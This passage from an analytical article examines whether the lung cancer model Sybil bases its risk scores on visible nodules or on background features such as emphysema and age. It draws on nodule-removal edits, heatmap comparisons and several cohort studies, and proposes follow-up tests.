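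If a heatmap method agreed closely with realistic edits in a large group of patients, doctors could use it in place of the edits for similar patients and regions of similar size. This would save time, since a heatmap takes seconds and needs no generator or nodule outlines. Close agreement would not justify ignoring the heatmap's dark areas, because HiResCAM and occlusion can agree perfectly and both miss gland B. A comparison with single removals therefore has to include some combined removals too. Agreement is also weaker evidence if the heatmap and the edits use the same crude fill, because both may then be measuring the model's reaction to black patches.

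Disagreement needs a diagnosis before anyone blames the heatmap:

| What the researcher sees | Possible cause other than a faulty heatmap | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The region is hot, but removing it changes nothing | Another region provides the same information | Remove both together |
| The region is cold, but removing it changes the score | The score is insensitive to small changes in the region | Fade the region out in steps |
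| The region is hot, but removing it raises the score | The method ignores signs | Compare the heat with the size of the effect |
| The order is right, but the sizes are wrong | The heatmap and the edit use different references | Recompute the heatmap with the edited scan as its reference |
| The result changes from one fill to another | The edit leaves traces | Run sham edits or use another generator |

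If none of these checks explains the disagreement, the heatmap has probably failed to measure what it was meant to measure. The disagreement is evidence against the attribution method itself only in this case.

A heatmap that passes a test may still be the wrong one to show a doctor, because the doctor wants to know whether the risk would fall if the nodule were absent, rather than if it were slightly fainter.

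## Whether a risk model should depend on more than nodules

Removing every annotated nodule from a cancer patient's scan sometimes leaves Sybil's score almost unchanged. Sobieski and colleagues regard this as flawed reasoning, because the tumour is on the original scan but the score comes from something else.

The argument for a model that depends on more than nodules starts with Sybil's purpose, which *Sybil* describes as predicting future cancer from the entire scan. Massachusetts General Hospital's *New AI Tool Predicts Six-Year Lung Cancer Risk* adds that the model does this whether or not nodules are visible, and that people with a negative reading but a high score might need closer follow-up. A model that depended only on nodules could not identify these people. Before a cancer forms, emphysema, scarring and signs of age may be the only evidence of risk on the scan.

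Sobieski and colleagues accept that the score should depend on background markers such as emphysema when a scan shows no sign of disease. They object only to scores that still depend on the background when a confirmed cancer is visible.

### The nodules' share in two sets of scans

To find out how common this is, they calculated the nodules' share of the predicted risk for every scan in iLDCT and the test portion of LUNA25.

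| Scans | Benign cases | Cancer cases |
|---|---|---|
| LUNA25 | Mostly low shares, with a long tail of high ones | Two peaks, one of them near zero |
| iLDCT | A larger tail of high shares | More weight on nodules than in LUNA25 |

The tail in the benign cases consists of patients whose harmless nodules account for much of their predicted risk. Sobieski and colleagues conclude from the peak near zero that Sybil "frequently ignores known lesions in favor of background context".

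That peak can include two kinds of patient. Some may have a low score, meaning Sybil missed their cancer, which is clearly an error. Others may have a high score that comes from the background, and only these scores are in dispute. Sobieski and colleagues do not report how many patients there are of each kind.

The labels in LUNA25 also come from biopsies, so some of the malignant nodules may have looked harmless on the scan, and a radiologist would have given those little weight too. If radiologists rated each nodule without knowing the diagnosis, their ratings would show how many of the low shares belong to tumours that looked suspicious.

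Sobieski and colleagues attribute the greater weight on nodules in iLDCT to its more severe cases. LUNA25's rougher masks may also explain part of the difference between the datasets, because they could have lowered the shares there.

Nodules that nobody annotated can also distort the result by more than a small addition to the baseline. In the earlier example of two redundant nodules, the nodules' share was 82%, but the score fell only when both were removed. If the annotators had marked only one, the share would have been zero, and Sybil would have seemed to ignore the marked nodule even though the score depended on the pair.

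### A correct score that did not come from the tumour

Sobieski and colleagues say that Sybil was right for the wrong reasons in one patient with cancer. It correctly gave the patient a high score, but the individual nodules had negative effects, as if they were evidence against cancer. A positive interaction cancelled out these effects, so the nodules' total contribution was about zero.

Hypothetical numbers for two nodules show what such a result means:

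| Nodules left in the scan | Logit | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 50% |
| Only A | −1 | 27% |
| Only B | −1 | 27% |
| Both | 0 | 50% |

Each nodule has an effect of −1, and their interaction is +2. The patient's actual scan has both nodules, and removing either one lowers the logit from 0 to −1, so each nodule raises the score in that scan. The negative effects describe what each nodule would do if it were the only one. It is therefore misleading to say that Sybil counted this patient's nodules as evidence against cancer.

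The total of zero is more serious because it means Sybil would have given the same high score to someone with the same lungs and no nodules. If many such people get cancer, the score was reasonable given the rest of the scan, but it left out the most important evidence. If few do, Sybil was right about this patient by luck. The removal test can't show which is true, and it doesn't identify what in the background raised the score. The cause could have been emphysema, an unannotated nodule or an object such as an ECG electrode.

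### Age and the nodule-free baseline

Sobieski and colleagues made a first attempt to find out what the background contains by comparing Sybil's output on each nodule-free scan with the patient's age. They used a mixed-effects regression, which can account for several scans from the same person. This output tended to rise with age in both LUNA25 (p = 0.05) and iLDCT (p = 0.027). They suggest that Sybil infers age from features such as bone density.

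Neither p-value is strong evidence alone. Fisher's method, which combines p-values from separate datasets, gives about 0.01, so there is probably some association. Its size is unclear because Sobieski and colleagues do not report how much the baseline rises per year of age. They describe the analysis as preliminary.

The explanation is even less certain than the association. Older smokers have usually smoked for longer, so they tend to have more emphysema, and they may also have more unannotated nodules. Any of these could raise the baseline with age even if Sybil did not respond to bone. Changing the bone density in a scan without changing the lungs would test the suggestion directly.

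Sobieski and colleagues also conclude that features of the whole scan have strong predictive power. A link with age doesn't establish this, because it doesn't take into account who got cancer. They could test the conclusion without new edits by calculating the AUC of the baseline. iLDCT would be the better dataset for this, because tumour remnants left by rough masks would make the background seem more informative than it is.

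### Predicting cancer without a large nodule

Other studies have measured how well a scan predicts cancer when it shows little or nothing suspicious. Yang, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning-based lung cancer risk assessment using chest computed tomography images*, trained four networks on images of the lungs that excluded the chest wall and the space between the lungs. For patients with cancer, they used only the lung without the tumour, reasoning that both lungs had been exposed to the same smoke and pollutants.

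They tested the networks on 1,306 scans without solid nodules larger than 8 millimetres. Of the people scanned, 52 had lung cancer within five years. The best network had an AUC of 0.820 overall and 0.786 on the scans with no nodules. Only 23 of the cancers were in this group, so the true AUC for it could be from about 0.67 to 0.90.

Sobieski and colleagues list this study among the validations of Sybil, but it tested different networks. It is also weaker evidence about lung damage than it seems. Men made up 86.5% of the people who got cancer and 31.8% of those who did not. For a yes-or-no predictor, the AUC is

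AUC = ½ + (share among cancers − share among others) / 2

so a model that knew only each person's sex would have reached 0.77. Men have larger lungs on average, which the network could easily detect. This is legitimate if the only aim is to predict cancer, but it leaves little of the 0.820 that must have come from signs of disease.

Yang and colleagues cite AUCs for Sybil of 0.81 on scans with nodules and 0.69 on scans without them. The second figure is close to the 0.70 for cancers not yet visible among Korean heavy smokers, and to the 0.717 that another network reached from a patch of lung tissue beside the nodule.

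That is also roughly what doctors could achieve without a scan-reading network. *Novel risk models based on screening history results* (Haddan, Rasool and colleagues, 2026) used NLST data and reported an AUC of 0.701 for people whose first scan was negative and whose cancer turned up at a later screening. The model used age, pack-years, smoking status, body mass index, emphysema, sarcoidosis (an inflammatory disease) and work in sandblasting. The groups and time periods differ, so the comparison is rough. If Sybil's background score mostly reflects age and smoking, a doctor who then raises a patient's estimated risk for heavy smoking will count the smoking twice.

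A newer model did much better. In *ScreenLungNet* (2025), Lin, Tan and colleagues trained it mainly on scans of 19,869 people screened in Wenling, China, to predict cancer within three years from nodules and features of the whole lung. They compared it with versions that used only the most suspicious nodule, several nodules, or the whole-lung features. The combined model was the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.93 on 14,966 NLST participants and 0.87 on those whose first scan was negative. According to Radiology Business' *Beyond just nodules*, the whole-lung version did worse than the several-nodule version among all participants but better among those with a negative first scan.

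This is the best evidence that a risk model should use more than nodules. However, it comes from a model built to combine nodules with the background, so it doesn't justify a score that depends on the background instead of a visible tumour.

Yee's *Consider global lung features on LDCT to improve cancer risk prediction* describes one patient, a 68-year-old man with 96 pack-years of smoking. His first scan showed no visible nodule in the lower left lung, but the model estimated his risk at 0.77, and a scan 14 months later showed a cancer there. The heatmap of the first scan had highlighted the tissue where the tumour later developed. If the heatmap was faithful, the model may have detected an early trace of that tumour rather than general smoking damage. A removal test that covers only annotated nodules would count both as background, even though a doctor would want to investigate an early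 trace of a tumour and could only monitor smoking damage.

Some developers already use Sybil's design deliberately to capture information from the background. *Beyond Size and Growth* (2025) describes a screening product that uses a variant of Sybil meant to capture emphysema, pleural thickening, inflammation and the number of lesions. The variant is also trained to put more attention weight on detected nodules, which may work against that purpose. Removing the nodules from the scan and rerunning the variant would show how much of its score comes from the surroundings.

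### Patients who all have a nodule

The opposite test uses only patients with nodules, so that the model can't succeed just by detecting a nodule. *Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in Patients with Persistent Pulmonary Nodules* describes a hospital study that followed 301 such patients, 62 of whom had cancer. Sybil's AUC for cancer within one year was 0.666 (95% interval 0.597 to 0.740).

This was a hard test for any model because radiologists had excluded nodules that looked clearly benign or highly suspicious. The Brock model did no better, with an AUC of 0.679. Sybil predicted a median one-year risk of 3.1% for the patients with cancer and 1.1% for the others.

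The figures don't show that Sybil did badly because it relied on the background. Emphysema was present in 54.8% of the patients with cancer and 34.7% of the others, so on its own it would have had an AUC of 0.60. A nodule of at least 10 millimetres was present in 87.1% and 61.5%, which gives 0.63. A model that relied on either one could have scored close to Sybil's 0.666. Running the removal test on these patients' scans would show which Sybil used. According to CHEST Physician, the group behind the Chicago study plans two prospective trials, one of which will include people with nodules found by chance. That trial could provide suitable scans.

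### What a score depends on, what predicts cancer and what causes it

Sobieski and colleagues correctly describe their method as causal, but the effect they measure is a change in Sybil's output. Deleting a nodule from a scan doesn't remove it from the patient. Similarly, they suspect Sybil uses bone density to infer age, but whether bone density affects Sybil's output is a very different question from whether it affects a patient's risk of cancer.

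| Question | Possible answer for bone density | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model's score depend on it? | Yes, if Sybil uses it to infer age | Edit the bones and rerun Sybil |
| Does it predict lung cancer? | Yes, because older people have less dense bones and more cancer | Follow patients and record who gets cancer |
| Does it cause lung cancer? | Probably not | Change it in patients, or rule out other explanations |

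If all three answers were correct, a drug that strengthened the bones would lower a patient's score without lowering her risk of cancer.

A removal test shows only what the model's score depends on. To call a score's dependence on the background a mistake, Sobieski and colleagues also need to know how well the background predicts cancer, which they can't learn by editing scans. They don't need to know what causes cancer, because a risk model can reasonably use a sign that causes nothing, as long as it remains a good predictor in the patients and hospitals where doctors use the model.

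Emphysema predicts lung cancer well in many studies. *Emphysema phenotypes and lung cancer risk* cites a lung cancer risk of 2.1% among never-smokers with emphysema, six times the risk among never-smokers without it. Emphysema may predict cancer without contributing to it, because smoke can cause both, and these never-smokers had been exposed to other people's smoke. *Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease and Altered Risk of Lung Cancer* (Koshiol, Rotunno and colleagues, 2009) notes that earlier studies had limited ability to determine whether smoking explained the link between lung cancer and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which includes emphysema.

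How well emphysema predicts lung cancer depends on how it is measured. A review by several European medical societies, the *ERS/ESTS/ESTRO/ESR/ESTI/EFOMP statement on management of incidental findings from low dose CT screening*, reports that most studies found a higher cancer risk when radiologists saw emphysema on the scan. The few studies that measured its severity automatically found a weak link or none. So even if editing scans showed that Sybil's score rises with emphysema, Sybil might be responding to an aspect of emphysema that barely predicts cancer.

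### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Sobieski and colleagues have so far measured the effects of their edits only on the base hazard. They could start by using the same edits to measure effects on each year's risk. If Sybil uses nodules to predict cancers that are already there and the background to predict later ones, removing the nodules should lower the one-year logit more than the six-year logit. A Chinese study of people with a negative first scan gives some reason to expect the background to matter more with time. Smokers and never-smokers had similar risks for two years, and a clear gap appeared only in the third, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Even after a clear scan, smokers face an elevated lung cancer risk* (2026).

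Editing emphysema alone would show how much of the baseline comes from it. The existing generator can't do this because it tends to replace emphysema with more emphysema, so researchers would need a generator trained on undamaged lungs. They should also add emphysema to healthy lungs to see whether the score rises. Emphysema can be spread through both lungs, so these edits would be far larger than nodule edits and would need sham edits of the same size.

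Following patients over time would test whether Sybil gives the background the right weight. Suppose Sybil gives 1,000 people without visible nodules a six-year risk of 10% each. If about 100 of them get cancer in that time, the high scores were justified, and if only 20 do, Sybil gives the background too much weight. Comparing them with people of the same age and smoking history but lower scores would show whether the scan helps predict cancer beyond what a questionnaire can.

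Testing the complaint about visible tumours requires a different comparison, between people with similar nodule-free baselines, with and without a suspicious nodule. If those with a nodule get cancer much more often but have the same scores, Sybil is discarding useful evidence, even if the background predicts cancer well.

Two new studies, both listed on the clinical trials site Syfrah (2026), could supply some of the data. The first will compare Sybil's two-year score with the cancers diagnosed within two years of the scan. If the Chinese result holds elsewhere, two years may be too short to test fairly whether the background predicts cancer. The second began in February 2026, aims to enrol 2,500 people and is due to run for about 12 years. Its researchers could run the removal test on the first scans now, record which people have high scores that depend on the background, and check years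 later how many of them got cancer.
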